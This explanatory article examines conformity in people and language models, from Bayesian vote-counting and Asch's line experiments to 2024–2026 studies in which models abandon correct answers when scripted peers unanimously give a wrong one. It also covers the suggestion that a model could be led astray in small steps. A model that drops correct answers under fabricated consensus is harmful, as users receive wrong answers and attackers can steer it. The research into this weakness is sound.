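# Groupthink and herding in groups of people and language models: how majority size, confidence and prestige change the weight given to evidence

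## What agreement among others is worth as evidence

People often change an answer after learning that others gave a different one, and so do language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The change can be a mistake, but it can also be the most sensible response, because other people's opinions are usually some evidence about the answer.

Five friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One of them does the sum in her head, gets $43 each and feels sure of it. Then the other four say, one after another, that they get $45, and she begins to doubt her answer, although the bill hasn't changed. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, discusses a version of this case in which only one friend disagrees. The two have split many bills before and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired or has drunk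 more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that the first friend should lose confidence in $43 and treat the two figures as roughly equally likely. Disagreement from four equally able friends should lower her confidence further. How much further depends on more than their number, above all on whether all four did the sum or three of them repeated the answer of the first to speak.

Conformity is changing one's answer toward the answer others have given. Social proof is treating what many people do or believe as a reason to do or believe it too. Herding is many individuals making the same choice because they saw others make it. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term, means poor decisions that a close-knit group makes because its members' wish to agree keeps them from thinking critically. Only groupthink is a failure by definition, so the woman at the table may well be right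 to switch to $45, even though she would be conforming.

### The odds on a majority

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone who considers it gets it right 70% of the time. A vote for B is then 7/3 times as likely if B is true as if A is true (0.7/0.3). By Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, each independent vote for B multiplies the odds on B by 7/3 and each independent vote for A divides them by 7/3, so a vote for A cancels a vote for B.

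A person's private signal, the evidence she has before seeing what others answered, enters the sum as one more vote. Say that hers points to A, that the two answers looked equally likely beforehand, and that everyone else says B:

| Others who say B | Votes for B minus votes for A | Odds on B | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
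| 5 | 4 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 7 | 6 | 161 to 1 | 99% |

The first row gives Christensen's conclusion about the two friends. By the third row, someone who keeps her own answer is probably wrong, and by the last she is almost certainly wrong, even though nobody has given her an argument.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) gives the general formula. If each source is right with probability p, and h sources favour an answer while k oppose it, their votes multiply the odds on that answer by (p/(1−p)) raised to the power h−k, so the proportion in favour doesn't matter. List compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is better supported, since its margin is 14 and the first jury's is 12. This is correct but hard to believe, partly because the formula takes p as known. A thousand independent jurors who were each right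 70% of the time would split about 700 to 300, so a 507 to 493 vote would be good reason to doubt the 70%.

The formula needs a prior probability as well. If B had a 1% chance of being right before anyone voted, three votes for it against one would raise that to about 5%, and the lone dissenter should keep her answer. List also assumes that sources are equally reliable whichever answer is true. A juror who votes "guilty" on weak evidence breaks that assumption. Her guilty votes are weaker evidence than her votes to acquit, so the margin alone no longer determines the odds.

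Agreement can count for more when there are more than two possible answers. If a source is right 70% of the time on a four-option question and its errors are spread evenly, 10% to each wrong option, its vote multiplies the odds on its answer against any one rival by 7. People who make mistakes independently rarely choose the same wrong answer, so four friends who all say $45 are harder to dismiss than four who say only "not $43".

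The case for yielding to a majority is stronger on easier questions, provided that the others see the matter as clearly and judge it separately. If everyone is right 99% of the time and three people disagree with a fourth, the odds are 9,801 to 1 that the three are right. Even a slight suspicion that the same thing misled all three would shrink those odds enormously.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

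The odds formula applies once the votes are in. An older result, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, gives how often a majority will be right. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, in a group of five 84% and in a group of eleven 92%. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem's two conditions. The first, competence, is that every voter is right more than half the time. The original version also assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right. If voters are right less than half the time, a majority can be less accurate than a single voter. For example, if each of three people is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. The second condition, independence, is that learning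 whether one voter is right gives no clue to whether another is. Voters can fail this condition even if they don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak can fail it because they have all heard the same lying witness.

A good reasoner counts the votes and then asks which of them are independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written another. All three are equally good at logic, so the count favours Beth and Chad by two to one, until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, which makes it one against one. Barnett's rule is that a further opinion counts only to the extent that one could not have predicted it from the opinions one already has. Chad's answer therefore adds no evidence if Beth's was enough to predict it.

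The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that copying can be informative. If Chad first checked Beth's reasoning, or just made sure that she was reliable, his copying is slight evidence in her favour. Barnett accepts this, and it is consistent with the rule, because a copier who might have declined to copy is not fully predictable. But the objection does not show that blind repetition adds evidence, or that agreement does when people reason in the same way without copying. In another of Barnett's examples, one woman sexes chickens by their head movements and millions of people do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the woman says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely.

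Accuracy matters as well as independence. If one person who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time decide by majority vote, the group will be right 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. The group does worse than the expert because majority voting gives equal weight to votes of unequal accuracy. In the odds calculation, the expert's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and each of the other votes by 1.5, so the other two together come to 2.25 and cannot outweigh the expert's. By the same calculation, someone who is right 99% of the time on a question and meets three dissenters who are right 70% of the time should still favor her own answer at nearly 8 to 1.

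Philosophers disagree about whether a person should count her own reasoning as just another vote. On what Barnett calls steadfast views, a person who has responded correctly to the evidence need not revise her belief when someone with the same evidence disagrees. Christensen quotes a related argument from Richard Foley that when someone contradicts me, I may discount that person's opinion because, by my lights, they have become unreliable on this point. But the friend whose answer is $45 can make the same argument with equal right. Being correct helps whoever is correct, though she cannot tell from her position that she is the one. If she uses a calculator, she then has a better signal, and the formula gives it a larger weight.

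### Following others as evidence and following them for approval

So far, others have mattered only as sources of information, but one may also want their approval. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers as evidence about what is true. Normative influence is following them to meet their expectations, and so gain acceptance or avoid disapproval, whatever one believes. The odds calculation can justify only informational influence.

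The two usually occur together, and they can lead people with quite different beliefs to say the same thing. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, interviewed students who had gone along with a unanimous group's plainly wrong judgments of the length of lines. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others had yielded so as "not to spoil your results". The first group would probably give the same answer in private, but the second would not, because they never believed it.

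Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate informational from normative influence in an experiment with 101 students at New York University. Each student matched lines while three others appeared to agree on a wrong answer 24 times. Students who sat face to face with the experimenters' accomplices and answered aloud followed the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. The average was 5.92 for students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw the others' supposed answers as lights. People who judge such lines alone average less than one error, so most of the effect remained even with the partitions. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this remaining effect largely to informational influence. They suspected that the comparison understated normative influence, since many students had not realised that their button presses were anonymous.

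In a third condition the partitions stayed, but the experimenters told the students that they belonged to one of twenty competing groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, even though following the others into a mistake hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group, compared with none of the 13 in the matching condition without a prize. Some of the rise could still be informational, because a prize gives the other members a reason to look carefully, which should make their answers better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard argued that the students already took the others to be willing and able to judge correctly in both conditions. With so few students, the remarks about obligation make up much of the case for attributing the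 rise to obligation rather than information.

They also had some students write down an answer before seeing anyone else's. In the anonymous condition, this cut errors from 5.92 to 1.37 when students wrote on a sheet of paper, and to 3.90 when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial. People can evidently feel bound by their own earlier answer much as they feel bound by the group's. Sticking to a first answer could only help here, because the others were always wrong. If the others had been right, it would have kept students from correcting their own mistakes.

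Later psychologists have kept the distinction between normative and informational influence, and have used the setting as a rough guide to which is at work. Bond argues in *Group Size and Conformity* (2005) that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face with the majority, and informational influence when they answer privately and hear from the majority indirectly. Both can occur in either setting, since someone answering alone may still want to please the experimenter, and someone answering in front of a group may really have changed her mind.

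### How a language model meets its peers

A language model receives other participants' answers as text. In a typical experiment, the prompt (the text given to the model) contains a question and a statement that several other participants all chose option B. The model then gives its own answer. The other participants are usually fictional. The researcher scripts them, as Asch scripted his accomplices, and can change their number, answers or job titles by editing a sentence. In other experiments, they are language-model agents, which are models in a system that passes each one's output to the others. These may be different models or copies of the same one.

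The nearest thing a model has to a private signal is its answer to the same question when the prompt contains no peers. Researchers can ask the question afresh as often as they like, which Deutsch and Gerard could not do with people, because the model carries nothing over between attempts unless the surrounding system stores it. But many models generate text partly at random, so an answer may change between two identical prompts, which is less of a problem with people. Switches toward the peers' answer therefore count as conformity only to the extent that they happen more often than they would without peers.

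Whether a model should switch to its peers' answer depends on how accurate they are, which the prompt often doesn't indicate. A model that is right 70% of the time on a set of questions should switch if three independent peers, each as accurate as it is, agree on a different answer. But if the researcher has scripted the peers to be wrong every time, every switch counts as a failure. This design can measure harmful revision, where the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, but not whether the same readiness to switch would lead to beneficial revision, from wrong to correct, with better-informed peers.

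The concept of informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a measuring instrument can influence a person in essentially the same way, so neither side has to want anything from the other. It is harder to tell whether normative influence applies. A model may have learned, from human writing or later training, to go along with a group in situations where people do so to gain approval. A changed answer alone does not show whether the model was doing this or treating its peers' answers as evidence.

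Conformity to peers also differs from sycophancy, which is agreement with the user. A model that abandons a correct A because the user writes "I think it's B" is being sycophantic, whereas one that does so because the prompt reports that three other agents chose B, when the user has expressed no view, is conforming. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement with the rater but doesn't directly reward agreement with other agents. The two are easy to confuse because the peers' answers often reach the model inside the user's message, and a user who quotes three votes for B may seem to favour B. To measure conformity, an experimenter has to keep the user neutral, or have the user and the peers disagree and see which of them the model follows.

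## Majority size and conformity in people

If people judge independently, each further person who agrees on an answer makes it more likely to be right. But in Asch's experiments from the early 1950s, the best known on majority size, the second and third people to contradict a student made the student much more likely to conform, while the fourth to the fifteenth had almost no further effect.

### Asch's line experiments

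In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had a group of male students match lines, with all but one of them following his instructions. For each of 18 pairs of cards, the students called out in seating order which of three numbered lines on one card was the same length as the single vertical line on the other. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he spoke. On 12 trials, the instructed students all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They answered correctly on the other six to make themselves believable. They didn't argue with the subject or look at him.

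The 123 students who faced a majority got 36.8% of the 12 critical trials wrong, compared with 0.7% for 37 students from a comparable college who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. The median among the 123 was three errors, but 29 made none and 35 made eight or more, including six who were wrong all 12 times. Asch stressed the size of the effect, but also that most answers were still correct.

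He then varied the number of opponents from one to 15:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Bond compared Asch's reports and found inconsistencies in these group sizes. A 1951 paper gives the majority in the main experiments as seven on one page and eight on another. The 1955 article gives six to eight in one place and six, seven and nine in another. The largest majority has 16 members in the 1951 paper and 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later. The 1951 paper also reports on 50 students who faced a majority of eight, while the 1955 article has results for seven and nine but none for eight. The increase in conformity between one opponent and three is too large for these discrepancies to explain. But the figures are too inconsistent to determine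 whether conformity rises slightly, stays level or falls slightly between four opponents and 15.

### The effect of one dissenter

Having one ally affected the results more than adding a dozen opponents did. Asch found that subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered truthfully as when the group was unanimous against them.

Counting votes doesn't explain a fall of that size. If one of seven opponents becomes an ally, the count goes from seven against one to six against two, so the margin falls only from six to four. A margin of four independent votes is still strong evidence. But an ally also makes it much less likely that the subject alone has poor eyesight or has misunderstood the instructions.

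Support for the correct answer can't fully explain why a dissenter reduces conformity, because the dissenter didn't have to be right. In one version of the experiment, the majority chose the less wrong of the two wrong lines and the dissenter chose the worse one. Subjects' errors fell to 9%, although nobody had supported the correct answer. Such a dissenter shows that people in the room can be badly mistaken, which weakens the majority as evidence. He also shows that people can disagree with the group without being harmed, which weakens the social pressure. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. When the dissenter's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate.

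In another series, an ally answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects made no errors during them. When he then joined the majority, subjects yielded about as often as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Subjects may have been treating his answers as evidence, since switching sides would cast doubt on his earlier answers but leaving would not. The difference would also make sense if they felt deserted when he switched.

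### Three formulas for the effect of numbers

Psychologists later tried to write formulas for the effect of majority size. In the three best-known formulas, N is the number of people in the majority and I is their influence on a person who faces them alone.

In Bibb Latané's social impact theory, a majority of N people has influence I = sN^t, where s is a constant that depends on the task and t is less than 1. Each additional person therefore adds less influence than the one before, but the total keeps growing. If t is 0.46, doubling the majority raises its influence by 38%.

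Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve, I = exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175)), where I is influence, N is the number of opponents, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The first opponent adds little influence, the second and third add a lot, and after that the curve is nearly flat. Their article gives the exponent as 1.75. Bond thinks this is a misprint, because 1.175 comes closer to reproducing their results.

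Brian Mullen used the other-total ratio, N/(N+1), which is the majority's share of the whole group. Mullen proposed that a lone dissenter stands out more as the majority grows, becomes more self-conscious and tries harder to match what the others do.

Bond scaled the formulas so that they roughly agree for three opponents. With his constants, they predict these shares of wrong answers:

| Model | Scaled formula | 1 opponent | 3 opponents | 8 opponents |
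| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social impact theory | 0.20 × N^0.46 | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| S-shaped model | 0.33 × exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175)) | 8% | 30% | 33% |
| Other-total ratio | 0.44 × N/(N+1) | 22% | 33% | 39% |

The S-shaped model comes closest to Asch's results, in which the error rate was 3.6% with one opponent and 35% to 37% with seven and nine. This is weak support, since Tanford and Penrod cited the same results as a reason for preferring an S-shape. Social impact theory fits the results badly, and with these constants it predicts an error rate above 100% for 34 opponents.

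According to Bond, the psychologists Campbell and Fairey suggested in 1989 that each kind of influence follows a different curve. Informational influence should follow Latané's curve, because the first person supplies the most information and the rest largely repeat it. Normative influence should follow an S-shaped curve, because disagreeing with one person is ordinary and carries no stigma, but disagreeing with several is uncomfortable.

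The odds calculation shows that evidence alone can produce both shapes, so an S-shaped curve isn't a sign that people are following the group for approval. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a woman believes the others answer independently and are each right 90% of the time. If she had a good look and is 99% sure of her answer, one opponent should raise the probability that she is wrong from 1% to only 8%, and three should raise it to 88%. If she had a poor look and is 60% sure, the first opponent should raise it from 40% to 86%, which leaves little for the next two to add. Campbell and Fairey's own experiment, in which students estimated numbers of dots, found a similar pattern. Going from one opponent to three had the larger effect when students had a good look and the majority was far off, while the first opponent had the larger effect when they had a poor look and the majority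 was nearer the truth.

### What later experiments found

Bond found only 16 studies that set one person against unanimous majorities of different sizes, and more than half of them went no higher than four. The one most often cited against Asch is by Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley (1968). Their 154 students sat in booths, answered privately and faced majorities of two to seven. Conformity rose in a straight line. But Bond noticed that the even-sized groups were all male and the odd-sized groups all female. Adding a person therefore also changed the sex of the subjects, and women have tended to conform somewhat more than men in such experiments. Comparing only groups of the same sex avoids this problem but leaves three majority sizes for each sex, too few to show the shape of a curve. Latané's group and Tanford and Penrod had both used the combined averages to test their curves.

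Bond then pooled 125 experiments, all of which used Asch's line task and set one person against a unanimous majority. On average, a majority raised the number of errors by 0.89 standard deviations, which is a large effect. He also estimated how much each further person added, starting from a majority of two:

| Setting | Experiments | Change per added person, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
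| Face to face, public answers | 79 | +0.057 |
| Separate booths, public answers | 28 | +0.034 |
| Separate booths, private answers | 10 | +0.088 |
| Face to face, private answers | 4 | −0.141 |

When people answered publicly, the size of the majority mattered little. Adding ten people to the majority would increase the effect by just over half a standard deviation, which is less than the average effect of having a majority at all. Even this increase comes mainly from one weak result with two opponents and from the larger effects with eight. Between three and seven opponents, the average effects show no clear trend, which gives some support to Asch's claim that three are enough to produce the full effect.

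The steeper slope for private answers in booths fits the idea that people who answer privately are mostly weighing evidence. But it comes from ten experiments that may differ from the others in ways Bond could not control for. The negative slope comes from only four. Bond suggests that a large group that is unanimously and obviously wrong may make people suspicious or provoke them into privately taking the opposite view.

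None of the three curves fitted significantly better than a straight line. The curves differ most in what they predict for a single opponent, but Bond's main comparison left such cases out. There is also almost no data on large majorities to test them with. One experiment had a majority of nine, and only Asch's own used a larger one.

Crowds in the street can be larger. Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz (1969) studied how strongly crowds of different sizes draw passers-by into looking where the crowd is looking. Mullen had counted this study as evidence for the other-total ratio, but Bond left it out of his review because the passers-by did not face a unanimous majority. They also had no answer of their own to give up. Someone who stops to look where a crowd is looking is using social proof, and loses a few seconds if there is nothing to see.

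### Differences between countries and decades, and the effect of payment

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Asch's task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Across countries, conformity tended to be higher in those that international surveys rate as collectivist, where people are expected to put the goals of their family or group before their own.

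Earlier researchers often compared a single new experiment with Asch's and looked for a cultural explanation. The psychologist Knud Larsen found less conformity among American students in 1974, more in 1979 and somewhat less in 1988, and each time attributed the change to the politics of the day. Bond and Smith objected that one of Asch's error rates was uncertain by ten percentage points either way, so an exact repetition could differ by that much through chance. Pooling experiments reduces this problem for the United States, but less so for other countries. Bond later analysed a largely overlapping set of 125 experiments, of which 98 were American, and most other countries had one each. National differences can also be hard to separate from differences in who makes up the majority. One study of Japanese students found less conformity than the American study it was modelled on, but the majority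 were strangers. In another, students conformed far more to friends than to strangers.

The conformity effect has persisted. At the University of Bern, Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, seated each of 210 subjects, most in their early twenties, with five assistants who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. On those six trials, subjects who earned nothing for correct answers made errors 33% of the time, which is close to Asch's figure and above the 25% average that Bond and Smith found in 44 strict replications. Subjects who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer made errors 25% of the time. The payment therefore reduced errors by about a quarter, and a larger sum might have reduced them further.

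Other experiments suggest that the effect of payment depends on how hard the question is. Franzen and Mader describe one by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in which 90 people acted as eyewitnesses alongside two others who were always wrong. A $20 prize for the best performers roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. With so few people the result is shaky, but it makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right should rely on her own eyes when she saw clearly and on other people when she didn't. An online experiment with 391 people fits this pattern. They answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each, and chose that answer more often when paid for being right.

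Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five questions about Swiss politics after the assistants had all said yes or all said no. When the assistants wanted more power for trade unions, 72% of subjects did too, compared with 29% when the assistants opposed it. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap is between people under pressure in opposite directions, and no group answered without pressure, so the effect of a single unanimous group could be about half as large. The figure therefore measures something different from the result for lines, though Franzen and Mader remark on how close the two are. They also point out that people may have had no firm view on such general questions.

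### How well people weigh a majority

To find out whether people follow majorities sensibly, researchers need tasks in which the majority, unlike Asch's, is usually worth following.

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested several majority sizes. In the first of four experiments, 99 people saw pictures of apples at two sites and chose the site that seemed to have more. They rated their confidence, saw how others had chosen and could then change their minds. The others were split 4 to 0, 6 to 2, 8 to 4, 5 to 3 or 7 to 5. Most of these splits were invented. The researchers told participants this in advance and paid them only for the trials with real splits, so participants had reason to take every split seriously.

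Under List's formula, splits of 4 to 0, 6 to 2 and 8 to 4 are equally good evidence because the margin is four in each, but people didn't treat them as equal. In the first experiment, people were more likely to switch answers when more people had voted and when a larger share of the voters agreed. In the second, 57 people judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. Only the share mattered, so four people who all agreed had more influence than eight who outvoted four.

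This needn't be a mistake, because List's formula takes the others' accuracy as known. If instead they are all equally accurate and any accuracy from 50% to 100% seems equally likely, a 4 to 0 split gives odds of 31 to 1 on the majority's answer. A 6 to 2 split gives about 10 to 1, and an 8 to 4 split about 6 to 1, because people who disagree are probably finding the question hard.

In the other two experiments, people chose whether to examine a problem themselves or see what others had answered. They chose to see others' answers more often when more were available. As people got better at the tasks in the third experiment, they relied less on groups of one or three, but their reliance on groups of five did not fall. People were also more willing to switch answers when they felt unsure, and their confidence predicted fairly well whether they were right. Morgan and colleagues found that using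 others' answers in all these ways improved people's own.

They also tested whether people follow majorities out of proportion to their size, as some theories of cultural evolution predict. They found this only when there were many other people, well over half of them agreed, and the subject had little confidence. Mercier and Morin (2019) reviewed this question in *Majority rules* and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet favour any one curve relating majority size to conformity.

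Their review finds people reasonably good at some parts of the problem. Even children of three and four are more likely to change their minds when three people contradict them than when one does. But adults commonly give their own opinion more weight than another person's, even when they have no reason to think themselves better judges. People also consistently underestimate how likely the majority in an assembly is to be right. So on private, difficult questions, people usually give a majority too little weight, whereas the lesson they tend to draw from Asch is that people give it too much.

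Mercier and Morin think that people handle majorities well when these are presented in a form their ancestors would have recognised, such as several people who each state a view. Percentages are a recent invention, and opinion polls sometimes move people towards the majority and sometimes away from it. The experiments of Morgan and colleagues fit this idea, since each person's answer appeared as a separate flash on the screen. But polls usually concern political preferences, where the majority may not be evidence of anything, so the form of presentation may not explain their mixed effects.

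### Why yielding to Asch's majority can be reasonable

The disagreement in Asch's task was hard to explain because the answer was obvious. A student judging such lines alone gets about seven in 1,000 wrong. Several others would almost never choose the same wrong line by coincidence, so either the student is wrong or something has misled all the others in the same way.

Whether he should give way depends on how likely he finds the second explanation, that something misled everyone else. If he thinks this would happen once in 100 cases, the odds that the majority is right are about 7 to 10, and he should narrowly keep his own answer. At once in 1,000 cases, the odds rise to about 7 to 1, and he should give way. The students had little basis for choosing between such figures. In fact, the experimenter had arranged the majority's answers. Asch stopped the experiment whenever a student showed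 that he suspected this, so the results leave out those few students.

The same reasoning could explain why enlarging the majority beyond three had little further effect. Three opponents are enough to rule out coincidence, and whatever could mislead three people at once could probably mislead 15. Asch's own explanation was similar. In a passage that Bond quotes, he wrote that the majority was "symbolic of what any portion of humanity might perceive". The plateau doesn't prove that the students reasoned this way, since three people may also be enough to make dissent embarrassing.

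An error that happens seven times in 1,000 can't explain 12 disagreements in one session. As the trials went on, a student had to consider whether he or the others had a lasting problem, and the trials on which everyone agreed gave him reason to think that the others could see well. Some of those who yielded concluded that they had a general defect. That conclusion was not absurd, but they then went along with the group to hide the supposed defect rather than to find the right line.

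Many students Asch interviewed went along with the majority even though they suspected that the others were copying the first person to speak or had been fooled by an optical illusion. Their conformity is harder to defend, because either suspicion was a good reason to discount the majority.

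## Majority size and conformity in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, starting fresh each time, to measure how much a majority changes the chance that the model gives a particular answer.

### Choosing a missing word

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models for conformity in October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They had the models fill in a missing word because they wanted a task as natural for a language model as matching lines is for a person. In one of their ten sentences, a student named Anna has studied for weeks but still has a feeling of "______" when she sees trigonometry problems in an exam.

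Each model filled in each blank 100 times, and the words it wrote at least five times were its favoured words. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then supplied words that the tested model had never written. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word, some partly similar and some very different. For example, GPT-6 Sol most often wrote "dread" for Anna's feeling, and Terra supplied "anxiety", "unease" and "excitement".

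The models then chose among four options: two of these words and two fillers with very different meanings. They chose 100 times alone and 100 times for each group size, after seeing the answers of one, two, five or ten other participants. These participants were fictional, and all gave whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is how much more often the model chose that word than it did alone, in percentage points. Alone, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread". It chose "anxiety" 22% of the time after seeing one other answer, 66% after two, 96% after five and 68% after ten. Because it started from zero, these percentages are also its conformity shifts.

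When the others gave a word that the model itself favoured, the model shifted toward it by an average of 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. When ten participants gave a word the model had never written, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's usual word, 24 if it was partly similar and zero if it was very different. Wherever a shift occurred, it grew as the number of participants rose to five, but changed by less than three points between five and ten. The models differed mainly in the size of the shift, which for favoured words with ten participants ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

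Most of these shifts are hard to call mistakes, because there is no single correct answer: Anna could feel dread or anxiety. A model that picks "dread" every time may only slightly prefer it, in which case five people choosing "anxiety" is fair evidence that the word is at least as suitable. The models almost never followed the group when doing so would have spoiled the sentence, for example by calling a nearly empty gallery "full". But they followed it to partly similar words almost as readily as to near-synonyms. The difference was only 3 to 7 points and could be due to chance.

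Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it. With ten participants, models moved 43 points from one never-written word to another when both words had something in common with the models' usual answer. They moved less than one point from either of those words to a very different one. A longer series of smaller steps might still work.

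### Correct peers and wrong peers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured how often language models changed correct answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to correct ones. They tested four small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again with their own first answer still in the conversation. Either all six peers were correct, all six gave the same wrong answer, or three were correct and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

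| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

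Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points, while unanimous correct peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They offer two possible reasons for the gap. The peers gave no arguments, which a model may need to solve a question it got wrong. The two rates also come from different questions, and those a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

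The choice of baseline also widens the gap. In the mixed group, the correct answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, a lead of two. Making all six peers correct raises this lead to six, a change of four votes. Making them all wrong turns it into a deficit of six, a change of eight. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer than the increases. When models had started with a wrong answer and all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. So models that started with a wrong answer moved to a unanimous answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

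The four models differed too much for the averages to describe any of them well. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed a unanimous group, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B seldom did. Mistral-7B abandoned half its correct answers even when its peers' answers were mixed. Some of these changes reflected instability rather than conformity, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed 44% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

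In another test, Qu and colleagues varied how many of the six peers gave a definite answer while the rest said they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when no peer gave a definite answer, 31.2% when two did, 31.5% when four did and 34.9% when all six did. The researchers interpret this as each additional peer having less effect, as Latané's theory predicts. But the peers who gave definite answers were always evenly split between the right answer and a wrong one, so the test measured the effect of more opinions rather than a larger majority. Llama-3.1-8B also didn't fit the pattern, changing fewer answers when all six peers gave definite answers than when none did.

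The researchers also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". Giving one peer in a mixed group a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, a title added only two or three percentage points. In another test, all the titled peers gave one answer and all the untitled peers gave another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. The titles may not have caused this rise, because five titled peers out of six are also a five-to-one majority, and the experiment had no five-to-one group without titles for comparison.

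*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on BenchForm, an early benchmark for such tests built from 3,299 reasoning questions. It also found that models differ more in how readily they follow others than in whether they do so more often when those others are right. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, and when they agreed on the right one, it corrected 98.7% of its mistakes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 9.2% and 12.0%.

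In BenchForm's best-known test, the Doubt protocol, the peers are wrong in several earlier rounds and right in the last one. If the model then gets a question wrong that it answers correctly alone, the benchmark counts this as conformity, although the model has moved away from its peers and so has not conformed in the ordinary sense. The rate averaged 47.2% across the largest model in each of five series, twice the rate with peers who were simply wrong.

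### Whether one dissenter frees a model

In Asch's experiments, one truthful ally cut errors to a quarter. Experiments on models have found small effects, no effect and even the reverse.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, added a peer who gave a different wrong answer from the other peers. This made Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B conform much less. It had less effect on Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which had conformed little to begin with. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models and found that a dissenter who gave the correct answer lowered conformity on general-knowledge questions from 22.8% to 15.3%. But Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that a correct dissenter made almost no difference to average conformity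 across 12 open-weight models, which was 13.3% without the dissenter and 14.1% with one.

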